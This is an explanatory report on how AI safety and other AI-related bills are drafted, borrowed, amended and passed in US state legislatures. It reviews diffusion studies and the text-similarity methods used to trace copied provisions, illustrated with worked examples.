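# How AI safety bills spread and change across US state legislatures

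## How a state bill is written, borrowed and changed

State legislatures write much of the law on artificial intelligence in the United States. Congress has debated general AI statutes but has not passed one. Lawmakers in all 50 states introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025, up from fewer than 200 in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a running tally by MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for clients.

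The people who write these bills seldom have to start from scratch, because they can take text from another state's statute, a company or an advocacy group. They and their colleagues then alter it, sometimes beyond recognition. A safety requirement that passes in one state may therefore appear in another state's bill unchanged, weakened or strengthened, or not appear at all. Political scientists have studied such borrowing for decades, but mostly on subjects such as smoking bans, lotteries and welfare benefits. The record on AI bills covers only a few legislative sessions.

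### From idea to law

Every bill needs a sponsor, a legislator who puts their name on it. The idea may be the sponsor's own, or it may come from a constituent, a state agency, a lobbyist or a news story about another state's law. The sponsor takes the idea to a drafting office, which in most states is a nonpartisan staff of lawyers who write it in statutory language and fit it to the existing code.

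Outside text enters a bill most easily at the drafting stage. A sponsor can give the drafters a finished document, such as another state's statute or a trade association's template, and ask them to adapt it to their state. The drafters will change the section numbers, agency names and any definitions that conflict with state law. It is generally not their job to judge whether the policy is a good idea.

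On introduction the bill gets a number, becomes public and goes to a committee. Sponsors often introduce the same text in both chambers at once, so that one proposal has two numbers until somebody merges them: the floor record of the New York State Senate (2022) has a senator moving to substitute Assembly Bill 9978 for the identical Senate Bill 8955. (Nebraska, with a single chamber, has no such twins.)

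Most bills die in committee without a vote. For the rest, much of the rewriting happens in committee. Witnesses and lobbyists bring proposed wording, sometimes line by line, and a sponsor short of votes has good reason to accept it. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) gives the example of Connecticut's SB 2, which began as a broad framework for "high-risk" AI. The version that passed the state senate in 2025 dealt mainly with transparency, but it did not become law.

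Members can amend the bill again on the floor, and then the second chamber repeats the process. If it passes a different version, the first chamber must accept the changes or negotiate a common text. An amendment can also replace a bill's entire text, which Californians call "gut and amend" when the new text is unrelated to the old. A bill's number therefore doesn't reliably indicate its contents, and anyone comparing two states' bills has to specify which versions.

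The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and the legislature can try to override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote. In a few states, including Illinois and Virginia, the governor may also send a bill back with specific changes for the legislature to accept or reject.

New York has a less formal way of doing this. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide by a group that monitors the state's government, describes how it works. The governor agrees to sign a bill that both chambers have passed, on condition that the legislature passes a second bill in the next session to change it. The governor's staff, the two legislative leaders and the sponsors negotiate the changes in private, while lobbyists and state agencies press for what they want. The deal is only a handshake agreement. The original bill is law until the governor signs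 the second one, usually between January and March, and the public may not see the second bill's exact wording until a legislator introduces it. Some chapter amendments only correct a wrong cross-reference, but Reinvent Albany complains that others gut the bill.

Outside text can enter even at this late point. When Governor Kathy Hochul opened talks on New York's frontier AI law, her proposal matched a California statute nearly word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which carried out the deal, repealed and replaced the entire article that the first bill had added. LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026) lists its introduction on 8 January 2026, Senate passage on 28 January, Assembly passage on 11 March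 and the governor's signature on 27 March.

### Why some legislatures have more help than others

This work takes staff and time, and states provide very different amounts of both. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' association, sorts legislatures into three groups. The averages below come from its *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021) and are based on surveys from 2014 and 2015, so the pay figures in particular are out of date.

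| Group | States | Share of a full-time job | Average yearly pay | Average staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time | 10, including California, Illinois and New York | 84% | $82,358 | 1,250 |
| Hybrid | 26, including Colorado, Connecticut and Texas | 74% | $41,110 | 469 |
| Part-time | 14, including Utah, Vermont and Wyoming | 57% | $18,449 | 160 |

State legislatures differ widely in staff, session length and pay. In NCSL's 2021 staff census, the legislatures of New York, California and Pennsylvania each had between 2,000 and 3,000 employees during session, while Wyoming and South Dakota had fewer than 100. Wyoming's constitution allows its legislature 40 working days in odd-numbered years and 20 in even-numbered years, according to Squire's *Full Time Part Time Legislatures* (2017). Four states, including Texas, hold no regular session in even-numbered years. California paid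 its legislators $104,118 in 2017, while New Hampshire paid $200 for a two-year term, according to FiscalNote's *3 Big Quirks That Make State Legislatures Different From Congress*.

Population explains part of this, because a larger state has more government to oversee and more money to spend on overseeing it. NCSL's *The State of Staff* (2009) adds economic conditions, party competition and tradition. But a small legislature is often a deliberate choice. Governing's *Full-Time, Hybrid, Part-Time Legislatures* describes the argument for one, which is that lawmakers who keep their day jobs stay connected to the people they represent. Powell and co-authors attribute the low salaries, short sessions and term limits to an old American distrust of government and politicians.

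*The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025) summarizes what political scientists call legislative professionalism as more staff, more days in session and better pay. A legislator with a 20-day session and no policy staff has an obvious reason to use a ready-made bill, but that alone isn't evidence that such legislators copy more.

### Terms for borrowing

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's choice of a policy influences whether other governments choose it (Braun and Gilardi 2006). Diffusion is hard to establish because it is a claim about causes. Two legislatures might pass similar chatbot laws after the same national scandal without either having looked at the other. Scholars call this growing similarity convergence, which Gilardi (2016) distinguishes from diffusion.

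Reinvention means the changes a later state makes to a policy it took from an earlier one. A model bill is a template, usually written by a company, advocacy group or association, for lawmakers in many states to introduce.

Text reuse is the appearance of the same or nearly the same wording in two bills, however it got there. It appeals to researchers because anyone with both bills and some software can find it. But it does not establish diffusion from one state to the other, since both sponsors may have used the same model bill. Diffusion can also happen without text reuse, if a sponsor takes the idea from another state and has the drafters write it in new words.

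### Why a policy spreads

The usual list of ways policies spread comes from *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008). They developed it for antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, and consider it relevant to states and countries too. The AI examples below are invented.

Learning means that lawmakers look at what a policy did elsewhere and adopt it if they think it worked. Suppose one state requires chatbots to direct users who mention suicide to a crisis line, and two years later its health department reports that more teenagers are calling the line. A committee chair in another state reads the report and introduces the same rule.

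Success is often hard to observe, so Shipan and Volden say lawmakers may take it as a sign that a policy works if many governments have adopted it and none has dropped it. That inference is unreliable for AI laws because they are so new. California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). A legislator who copied one of them in early 2026 could have learned something about the politics, such as who objected and what it took to pass, but almost nothing about whether the law made anyone safer.

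Economic competition influences a state's policy when another state's policy affects its economy. For example, a legislature might drop a plan to license AI developers because a neighbouring state requires no license and a large employer has threatened to move there. Competition can also encourage a state to adopt a policy when firms benefit from having the same rules on both sides of a border.

In imitation, lawmakers care more about which state adopted a policy than about what the policy does, and they want their own state to resemble that one. Shipan and Volden compare this to a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. For example, the governor of a small state might want it to look like a technology hub and ask an ally to introduce California's AI statute, without checking whether it would apply to any company in the state.

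Coercion comes mostly from higher levels of government. Congress once threatened to withhold highway money from states that kept a low drinking age. It could similarly deny school technology grants to any state that has not banned AI-made sexual images of children, and a legislature that had ignored the subject would then pass a ban within weeks. A higher government can also block policies through preemption, where its law overrides those of the governments below it. Preemption makes adoption less likely because there is little point in passing a rule that will have no force.

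Shipan and Volden admit that real cases do not fit neatly into these categories. A neighbour's new law is at once something to learn from, a change in the competition and an example to imitate. Scholars also disagree about which mechanisms belong on the list. The consensus that Gilardi describes covers learning, competition and emulation (roughly, imitation), but not coercion. The distinction still matters because the mechanisms have different implications, and a finding that states tend to act after their neighbours do is compatible with nearly all of them. Lawmakers who learn from other states will tend to adopt policies that work, while those who imitate may adopt one that does not suit their state.

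### The kinds of AI bill, and how few become law

Nearly every legislature that met in 2026 took up AI bills, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association. "AI bill" is a loose label, and five kinds are common enough to distinguish.

Frontier safety bills apply to developers of the most capable general models, which existing laws define as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bills concern catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, for instance from a weapon that a model helped someone build. They get much attention but are rare. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports a handful each session, among thousands of AI-related bills. Even in the narrower set of bills affecting private companies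 that Gluck and colleagues classified in 2025, those on frontier and foundation models made up only 2.9 percent.

Bills on automated decision systems cover software that makes or shapes decisions about people, as in hiring, lending or housing. The best-known example is Colorado's 2024 law. Such bills accounted for 11.7 percent of the total in the same classification.

Chatbot bills cover conversational products, especially companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship with the user. The bills typically require a warning that the chatbot is not human and some response to users who talk about harming themselves. This was the busiest area of 2026. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted more than 100 chatbot bills and 14 laws by July.

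Synthetic media bills restrict AI-generated or AI-altered content or require labels on it. They cover deepfakes, which are convincing false images or recordings of real people, and many other kinds of content. States passed 67 deepfake laws in 2025, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Pennsylvania's SB 806, which the governor signed in October 2026, applies to advertising and requires advertisers to disclose AI-made content that would mislead buyers about a product, according to Sidley's *AI Monitor* (2026).

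Study bills set up a task force or commission to examine AI and report back. CCIA approves of the examples it lists from Massachusetts, New Jersey, Texas and West Virginia in *Artificial Intelligence 2025 State Landscape* (2025). A task force poses little threat to companies, so a state that has "acted on AI" by creating one has done something very different from a state that has passed a frontier AI law.

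Most bills introduced do not become law. Of the 1,208 bills of 2025, MultiState counts 145 that did, or 12 percent. That is about normal, since fewer than 15 percent of all state bills pass. A large number of introductions is a sign that legislators are interested in a subject, or that somebody is lobbying them about it, but it is a poor measure of what companies have to do.

Both numbers are uncertain. For enacted laws in 2025, Brennen counts 159, while MultiState's own year-end review counts 144. Totals depend heavily on how central AI must be to a bill. CAID (2026), a university data center in Denver, found that AI was the main subject of 38 of the 108 AI-related bills in a Colorado tracker. Counts of introduced bills can also include the same text twice. Of the 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over from the first year. In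 the other 21, sponsors had to reintroduce them, so the same bill could be counted in both years.

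## Studies of which states pass AI laws, and when

Political scientists have a standard method for studying why one state adopts a policy and another doesn't, which counts of bills and laws don't explain. They developed the method on older policies, such as lotteries, and have only recently applied it to AI.

### How event history analysis works

The method is event history analysis, which is related to the techniques medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry brought it to the study of state policy in a 1990 article on lotteries. According to Mallinson and Jansa's *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (2025), scholars before then examined either a state's own characteristics or the influence of other states, and rarely both together.

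The researcher starts with a table that has one row per state per year, beginning in the year the first state adopted the policy. A row gets a 1 if the state adopted the policy that year and a 0 if it did not. A state has no rows after the year it adopts, because the table tracks only first adoptions. If one state passes a chatbot law in 2023 and Ohio follows in 2026, Ohio has four rows: 0, 0, 0 and 1. A state that still has no law when the data end has only zeros, and the researcher can't tell whether or when it will adopt one.

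Each row also holds facts about the state in that year, such as its income, its governor's party and the number of bordering states that already have the policy. The researcher then estimates how these facts relate to the hazard, which is the chance that a state adopts in a given year if it has not done so already. A common version of the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the hazard, the x's are the facts about the state, a sets the starting level, and the b's are coefficients that the researcher estimates. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of adopting, so a coefficient of 0.7 means that raising its x by one unit roughly doubles those odds. A coefficient of 0 means that its x makes no difference to the odds.

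Berry and Berry's data ran from 1964 to 1986, by which time 27 states had a lottery. They found that electoral politics, poor state finances and lotteries in bordering states all predicted adoption. Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke re-estimated the model in *Persistent Policy Pathways* (2014). On average, a state had about a 2 percent chance of adopting a lottery in a given year if no bordering state had one, and a 13 percent chance if four did. Economic competition is an easy explanation, because people drive across the border to buy tickets, but a legislature's losses are less obvious when a neighboring state regulates chatbots.

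### Working out who follows whom

Counting neighbours assumes that states mostly watch the states they border. Desmarais and colleagues tried to find out which states follow which, using nothing but the order in which they adopted 187 policies. (The journal version of their paper came out in 2015.)

The researchers used an algorithm called NetInf, which takes the list of adopters and adoption dates for each policy and looks for arrows from one state to another that would explain many of these lists at once. For example, if Oregon adopts policy after policy soon after California, an arrow from California to Oregon explains many adoptions, so the algorithm adds it. A single case means little, and long gaps count for less than short ones. The researchers tried many combinations of the number of arrows, the years of history and the average delay between adoptions. The combination that best predicted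 later adoptions was 300 arrows, 35 years of history and an average delay of two years. They drew a new network for every year from 1960 to 2009, each time using only earlier adoptions.

Only 10 to 20 percent of the arrows joined states that share a border. Many arrows started from New York and California, as expected, but many also started from Florida, which earlier rankings of innovative states had placed 12th or 13th. Florida was less often the first adopter than the other two. But New York and California never adopted many of the policies Florida pioneered, so the states that took up those policies must have been following some other state.

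The study checked its network against newspaper reports of laws "modeled after" those of a named state. States with more such reports also had more outgoing arrows, with a correlation of 0.70, or about 0.50 on a logarithmic scale that reduces the weight of New York and California. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the network picks up real borrowing. The best reason for doubt comes from the study's own simulation, in which states decided purely on their own characteristics, without influencing each other. NetInf still drew arrows between similar states.

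The algorithm also needs a lot of data. Each year's network used about 1,900 adoptions, and the AI laws passed so far are probably too few and too varied to support a network of their own. The arrows describe states' habits across all policies, not how any one policy spread. A later paper, *A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator*, presents a way to estimate the arrows and the event history model together.

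### Party and geography

If neighbours account for few of the links, party may explain many of the others. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) compares the two explanations using 602 policies that states adopted between the 1950s and 2020.

For each state that has not yet adopted a policy, DellaVigna and Kim take the nearest third of the other states (15 of 47, because they leave out Alaska and Hawaii) and calculate whether more of these have adopted it than chance would predict. The result is a score between −1 and +1. If 16 states have the policy and 5 of them are among the nearest 15, that is about what chance predicts, and the score is 0.01. If 10 of them are, the score is 0.998. DellaVigna and Kim calculate the same kind of score for states with similar populations and economies, states that vote alike in presidential elections, and states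 under the same party's control. All the scores have the same scale, so their coefficients can be compared.

The coefficient for geography rose only slightly between the 1970s and the 2010s, from 0.36 to 0.42, while the coefficient for similar voting rose from 0.10 to 0.48. Party control was an erratic predictor until the 1990s, but by the 2010s it was the strongest, at 0.64. For a state with a 5 percent chance of adopting in a given year, moving the party score from 0 to 1 raises the chance to about 9 percent, compared with about 7 percent for the same change in the geography score.

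Party now predicts adoption better than geography does, though geography still helps predict it. The party result applies only to states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. For a state with a divided government, adoption by other divided states did not help predict whether it would adopt.

DellaVigna and Kim tested whether party control is just a stand-in for what voters want by adding survey measures of voters' policy views, along with migration between states. The coefficient for similar voting fell by almost a third, but the one for party control barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.55 in the 33 states with enough survey data. They also looked at states where one party gained full control. From 1990 on, the yearly chance of passing policies that lean the new government's way rose by about 2 percentage points relative to policies that lean the other way. There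 was no such rise before 1990. This comparison is their only evidence about cause and effect. They describe their other results as patterns, and note that two states may adopt the same policy because they share a lobbyist.

DellaVigna and Kim also simulated how a hypothetical policy would spread from California. When they used their model's coefficients for the 1990s, the policy spread mostly through the West and to some similar states elsewhere, such as Florida. With the 2010s coefficients, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it.

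The frontier AI laws fit the newer pattern so far. New York and Illinois passed theirs after California, which is far from both, and Democrats fully control all three state governments. But all three are also among the few states that NCSL classes as having full-time legislatures, and three cases are too few to separate the effect of party from that of money and staff.

### What predicts AI laws

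*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) used event history analysis to model when each state first passed an AI law. It covered 181 bills from NCSL's database for 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. States under unified Democratic control and states with large economies were more likely to pass an AI law, although both results were statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a loose standard. Higher unemployment and higher inflation were associated with fewer laws.

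To test for diffusion, the model includes whether a bordering state already had an AI law and whether an ideologically similar state did. Neither had a statistically significant effect. But the model has 15 predictors and at most 27 laws to fit them to, so its estimates are very imprecise, and the results don't show that states ignored each other. The coefficient for a bordering state's law is 0.86, with a standard error of 0.94. The true effect could plausibly be anything from cutting the odds of adoption by more than half to multiplying them almost fifteenfold.

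Parinandi makes a similar point in *Making AI policy* (2025), a Niskanen Center podcast episode. He says the result "doesn't mean that diffusion isn't happening", and that the measure can also err the other way, by counting it as diffusion when two states work on the same idea independently. He thinks consumer groups were the main drivers of laws that protect the public, and large technology companies of laws that promote the industry. He also said in August 2025 that states were not yet passing copycat AI laws, but four months later Governor Hochul offered New York's legislators a near-copy of California's.

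The economic findings are less reliable than they look. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that lawmakers avoid AI in hard times because voters associate it with lost jobs. That's possible, but their inflation figure is the national rate, which is the same for every state, so it can't explain why only some states acted in a given year. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short, so the two effects are hard to separate.

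The votes of individual legislators provide much more data. Parinandi and colleagues collected 3,003 of them and had two people read each bill to decide whether it protected consumers, for example by banning discrimination by algorithm. Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes on consumer protection bills, but they were still likely to do so. The predicted chance of a yes vote was 84 percent for a Republican and 99.8 percent for a Democrat. The parties did not clearly differ on the other bills, which mostly concerned economic development. Bills without enough support rarely reach a final vote, so these figures probably understate how much the parties disagree. The disagreement was also growing, and by 2022 the average AI vote divided the parties more than the average vote on other subjects.

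These data stop just before ChatGPT drew legislators' attention to AI. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, covers the boom that followed, but it examines which states introduce AI bills, not which pass them. It gives its period as January 2023 to October 2025, though its methods section describes the 385 bills as those of the 2025 session. Either way, its definition of an AI bill must be much narrower than MultiState's, because MultiState counted about three times as many bills in 2025 alone.

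The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by states with the same outcome, whereas a regression usually estimates a separate effect for each condition. A Democratic-leaning electorate combined with a young population went with a large number of AI bills, as did high income combined with a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington had both combinations. States with few bills had a Republican-leaning electorate, or an older population combined with either low income or a Republican governor.

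Denford and colleagues summarize this as two barriers. The material barrier is a lack of money and administrative capacity, and the ideological barrier is a distaste for regulation. Either barrier alone can stop a state from acting. The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, because a grant for technical staff might help a poor state but would do little for one whose leaders oppose regulating AI at all.

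The study is weaker evidence. It omits what other states had done, so it can't detect diffusion. Its count of bills is also biased towards legislatures that introduce a lot of bills on every subject.

### Introducing bills and passing them

The states that introduce the most AI bills do not pass an especially high share of them. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) followed 386 bills up to 20 October 2025 and found that richer and better-educated states had more failed bills and higher failure rates.

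In a 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Eunji Emily Kim reached a similar result using regressions on more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025. A bill was more likely to pass if its sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Passage was also more likely with more co-sponsors, more technology jobs in the state and greater institutional capacity. Bills were less likely to pass in states with a larger economy, a better-educated population or a higher Republican share of the presidential vote.

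This result is compatible with Parinandi and colleagues' finding that states with large economies were more likely to pass AI laws, because a state's chance of passing a law differs from the chance that a given bill passes. For example, a large state that passes 10 of 100 AI bills would have more laws than a small state that passes 2 of 5, and would probably have passed its first one earlier, but any given bill would be more likely to pass in the small state. Kim suggests that wealthy, educated states have more interest groups to satisfy and more demanding procedures. Denford and colleagues offer much the same explanation, but neither has tested it directly.

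Passage also depends on what a bill does. In the follow-up study, 44 of the 114 bills on what Denford and colleagues call responsible governance passed, or 38.6 percent. The rate was 15.5 percent for bills on transparency and trust, which include rules on deepfakes and chatbots, and lower still for bills protecting individuals. The gap may shrink, since 80 percent of the transparency bills were still pending. Denford and colleagues suspect that the governance bills mostly set up ordinary oversight of government operations, which few people oppose.

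In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) measured this difference across many more bills. They searched about 1.45 million state bills for AI terms and found 3,124 that were clearly about AI. A language model then sorted these bills, and people checked the results. It classed 61.7 percent as regulatory, about a quarter as purely procedural (the class for study bills), and the rest, roughly one in eight, as promoting AI.

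"Regulatory" is a broad term. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), a data supplement to the report by Gluck and colleagues, found that only about 30 percent of the AI bills NCSL tracked in 2025 placed obligations on industry. The two figures come from different sets of bills, but they need not conflict. A bill that limits how the police use facial recognition, or punishes people who make sexual deepfakes, regulates AI without requiring anything of an AI company.

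These percentages, like the totals, depend on what researchers count as an AI bill. The Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker* searches bills for about 128 word patterns. Its staff checked an earlier list against roughly 650 bills they had read, and dropped 36 patterns, including "bias", "token" and "temperature", because they kept appearing in unrelated bills. The staff also warn that their bill data have no standard record of how far each bill has progressed, which makes pass rates harder to compare.

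### What adoption dates leave out

Researchers usually choose policies that many states have adopted, since there is little to model otherwise. Mallinson and Jansa call the result pro-innovation bias, in which policies that stall after a few states tend to be left out of the data, even though the reasons they stalled may be interesting. Their example is the Health Care Compact, an agreement asking Congress to hand health policy to the states, which only four conservative states had joined when researchers studied it. DellaVigna and Kim leave policies with fewer than five adopters out of their model. If no other state followed California, New York and Illinois in passing frontier laws, a future study with the same cutoff would exclude those laws.

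Early studies of how a policy spreads can mislead, because the first states to adopt it often differ from those that adopt it later. In 2018 Hannah and Mallinson found that medical marijuana laws were spreading between ideologically similar states, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the analysis with more years of data. Mallinson and Jansa mention the work of Parinandi and colleagues as another early study, of a policy whose eventual spread nobody can yet judge. Finding no effect from neighbouring states in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about 2026.

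The biggest problem for studying safety provisions is that a date of adoption doesn't show what a law contains. Parinandi and colleagues' adoption model codes every AI law as 1, so Utah's SB 96 of 2020, which set up a partnership between universities and companies to promote AI, counts the same as Colorado's SB 169 of 2021, which deals with insurers whose algorithms discriminate. DellaVigna and Kim likewise record only whether a state adopted a policy, not how strong its version was or whether the state later repealed it. Such data would record New York's frontier law as a single 1 and would not show that its text was later replaced.

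## Studies that measure copied text

New York passed a frontier AI law after California did, but the adoption dates don't show how much of California's text New York copied. Researchers have to compare the bills themselves to measure that, and software now lets them do this for hundreds of thousands of bills at once. The result is usually a similarity score, which measures how alike two texts are. Scores from different studies are not interchangeable, because some methods count shared words, while others line up matching passages or compare individual sentences.

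### Counting shared words

The simplest method ignores word order. The researcher counts how often each word appears in each text, then compares the two sets of counts with a formula called cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the number of times word i appears in text A, and bᵢ is the same count for text B. The score is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

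In the invented provision "a large frontier developer shall publish a framework", the word "a" appears twice and six other words appear once each, so the squared counts add up to 4 + 6 = 10. If a second bill changes "shall" to "may", the two versions still share both uses of "a" and five other words, so the top of the fraction is 4 + 5 = 9 and the score is 9/10, or 0.90. Changing "framework" to "protocol" instead also gives 0.90.

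Yet only the change to "may" removes the duty, because a developer that may publish a framework is free not to. The change to "protocol" probably makes no difference, provided the bill defines the two words alike. (Bills do use both names for a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.)

In a real bill of several thousand words, either change would lower the score by less than a thousandth. Some researchers also drop very common words before counting. If their list includes "shall" and "may", the version without the duty scores 1.00. Any rearrangement of the same words also scores 1.00, so "the developer shall notify the agency" and "the agency shall notify the developer" are identical by this measure.

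Cosine similarity is still a way to make rough comparisons of many long texts with little computation. Gray and co-authors (2018) used it on bills for 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014, to test whether less professional legislatures copy more.

### Lining up matching passages

Alignment takes word order into account. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which comes from molecular biology and matches genetic sequences. It finds the stretch of one text that best matches a stretch of another. The researcher sets a reward for each matching word and penalties for each mismatch and each gap, where one text has a word that the other lacks.

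The paper's example is a pair of bills on a balanced-budget compact. Alaska's contains the words "is amended by adding new sections to read: article 6", and North Carolina's contains "is amended by adding a new article to read: article 80". Both then continue "compact for a balanced budget". Suppose that a match earns 2 points and a mismatch or gap loses 1 (I chose these values for illustration). The five words of that shared phrase alone earn 10 points. Extending the match back to "is amended" adds eight matching words, two mismatches and a gap, which raises the total to 23, so the algorithm keeps the longer stretch.

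Linder and colleagues applied this method to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, including bills that failed. Aligning every pair would have taken too much computing, so they used a search engine to find the 500 most similar bills for each bill and aligned it only with those. This produced about 225 million alignments, most of them trivial. The median alignment score was 18, while about 1.3 million pairs scored above 100 and about 43,000 scored above 1,000.

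Some matches are not evidence of copying, because bills are full of stock phrases. The formula that opens a New Jersey bill can match another state's for ten words or more even when the policies are unrelated. To correct for this, the researchers measured how similar each match was, on average, to a random sample of 1,000 other matches. They then multiplied the match's score by 1 minus that average. A match with a raw score of 100 would drop to 90 if its wording were unusual (an average of 0.1) and to 40 if it were common (an average of 0.6).

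Bills with closely matching text can still differ in policy. A New Jersey bill on renewable energy makes taxpayers spread a tax credit over five equal installments. It had a match score of 110 with a Georgia bill that contains much the same sentence but specifies four installments.

Linder and colleagues tested whether their scores measure how similar bills are in policy. In one test they used NCSL tables that group bills from different states by subject. They found 1,000 of the listed bills in their collection, which formed about 490,000 pairs from different states. Six percent of these pairs were in the same table. Pairs with scores above 100 were very likely to be in the same table, but most pairs in the same table scored far lower. On a summary measure of accuracy, cosine similarity got 0.15 and alignment got 0.17, compared with 0.06 for random guessing. A high score is therefore good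 evidence that two bills propose similar policies, but a low score is weak evidence that they don't.

For another test, they used the diffusion network that Desmarais and colleagues had inferred from adoption dates. Pairs of states linked in that network had total alignment scores about 46 percent higher than other pairs. This is encouraging because the network contains no information about wording. But each total sums the scores for all of the two states' bills, and the analysis adjusts for the number of years of data, not the number of bills. States that introduce many bills, such as New York, may account for part of the difference.

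The last test compared the scores with the sponsors' ideologies, using existing estimates of where legislators stand on a left-right scale. Ideology made almost no difference for typical pairs of bills, but the sponsors of the highest-scoring pairs tended to be closer together on that scale.

The researchers then used the scores to compare the parties. About 0.66 percent of pairs of Republican bills from different states scored above 100, compared with 0.43 percent of Democratic pairs. Republican pairs were also about twice as likely to score above 5,000, but there was no clear difference at the 1,000 threshold. Linder and colleagues' explanation is that Republicans are a more unified ideological movement, so their bills appeal to Republicans in other states, while Democrats are a coalition of groups whose demands vary by state. Republican legislators might also have used more model bills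 in those years, and the scores are consistent with either explanation. The finding also predates nearly all AI bills.

Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* that alignment has trouble with provisions that a drafter has paraphrased or rearranged. (This is not the Kim who wrote the dissertation on AI bills.) They asked people to label 4,721 pairs of subsections from bills in Congress on a five-step scale from unrelated to identical. A language model had rated every pair at least 0.85 out of 1 for similarity, yet people judged 51 percent of them unrelated.

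Training language models on these labels and on artificially altered pairs made them better at the task. The researchers kept "identical" and "almost identical" as separate labels because a single word can change the policy, as when "tax credit" becomes "tax exemption".

### Matching sentences with three model bills

Fuzzy matching counts the character deletions and insertions needed to turn one sentence into another. Turning "shall" into "may" takes four deletions and two insertions. The two versions of the invented provision have 102 characters in total, so a difference of six edits makes them 94 percent alike. Turning "framework" into "protocol" takes 13 edits. Those two versions have 103 characters in total, so they are 87 percent alike.

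| Change to the provision | Cosine similarity | Alignment, out of 16 | Fuzzy match | Does the duty survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "shall" to "may" | 0.90 | 13 | 94% | No |
| "framework" to "protocol" | 0.90 | 14 | 87% | Yes, if the definitions agree |

The alignment scores use the same rewards and penalties as the balanced-budget example. They differ only because "framework" is the last word, so the algorithm can stop before the mismatch. Fuzzy matching scores the version without the duty as the closer copy because "shall" and "may" are short words.

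Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) applied fuzzy matching to AI bills in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*. Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) released the study in January 2026. It covers 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 of them in Congress and the rest in the states and Washington, D.C.

The researchers compared the bills with three model bills. The human resources software company Workday reportedly developed one, and the others came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). The researchers split each text into sentences and ignored those with fewer than ten words. They then compared each sentence of each model bill with the closest-matching passage in every bill. A bill counted as highly similar if at least 10 of the model bill's sentences reached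 80 percent similarity.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the similar bills were |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

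These 25 matches involve at most 1.4 percent of the bills. The study looked for only three templates and did not systematically compare the bills with one another, so this figure is not an estimate of how much copying goes on. It would miss a bill copied from another state's statute unless that statute also resembled one of the templates.

The results also depend on the ten-sentence threshold. Reporters at The Record found similarities between Workday's text and six state bills. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of these, but Connecticut's SB 2 fell below the threshold. Oklahoma's HB 3835, which the reporters had not listed, met it. Ten sentences are a smaller share of a long template than of a short one, so the counts for different templates aren't fully comparable. The researchers also shortened 245 long bills to the passages around AI keywords, keeping 23 percent of the text on average,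 so they could have missed matches elsewhere in those bills.

Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may help explain why Workday matches fell from five in 2024 to one in 2025. This is a reasonable guess, but the numbers are small and the 2025 figure covers only three and a half months.

A more detailed comparison of two texts shows which parts a sponsor kept. The researchers made a grid with the sentences of the Lawyers' Committee's model bill along one side and those of the AI Civil Rights Act, a 2024 bill in Congress, along the other. The matches form an almost unbroken diagonal line, which means that the bill follows the template nearly sentence by sentence. The line breaks at the template's title on data security, which the bill leaves out. For anyone tracing a safety requirement, a break like this is more useful than an overall score, because it identifies the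 missing provision. (The ACLU, which co-produced the study, had endorsed the bill.)

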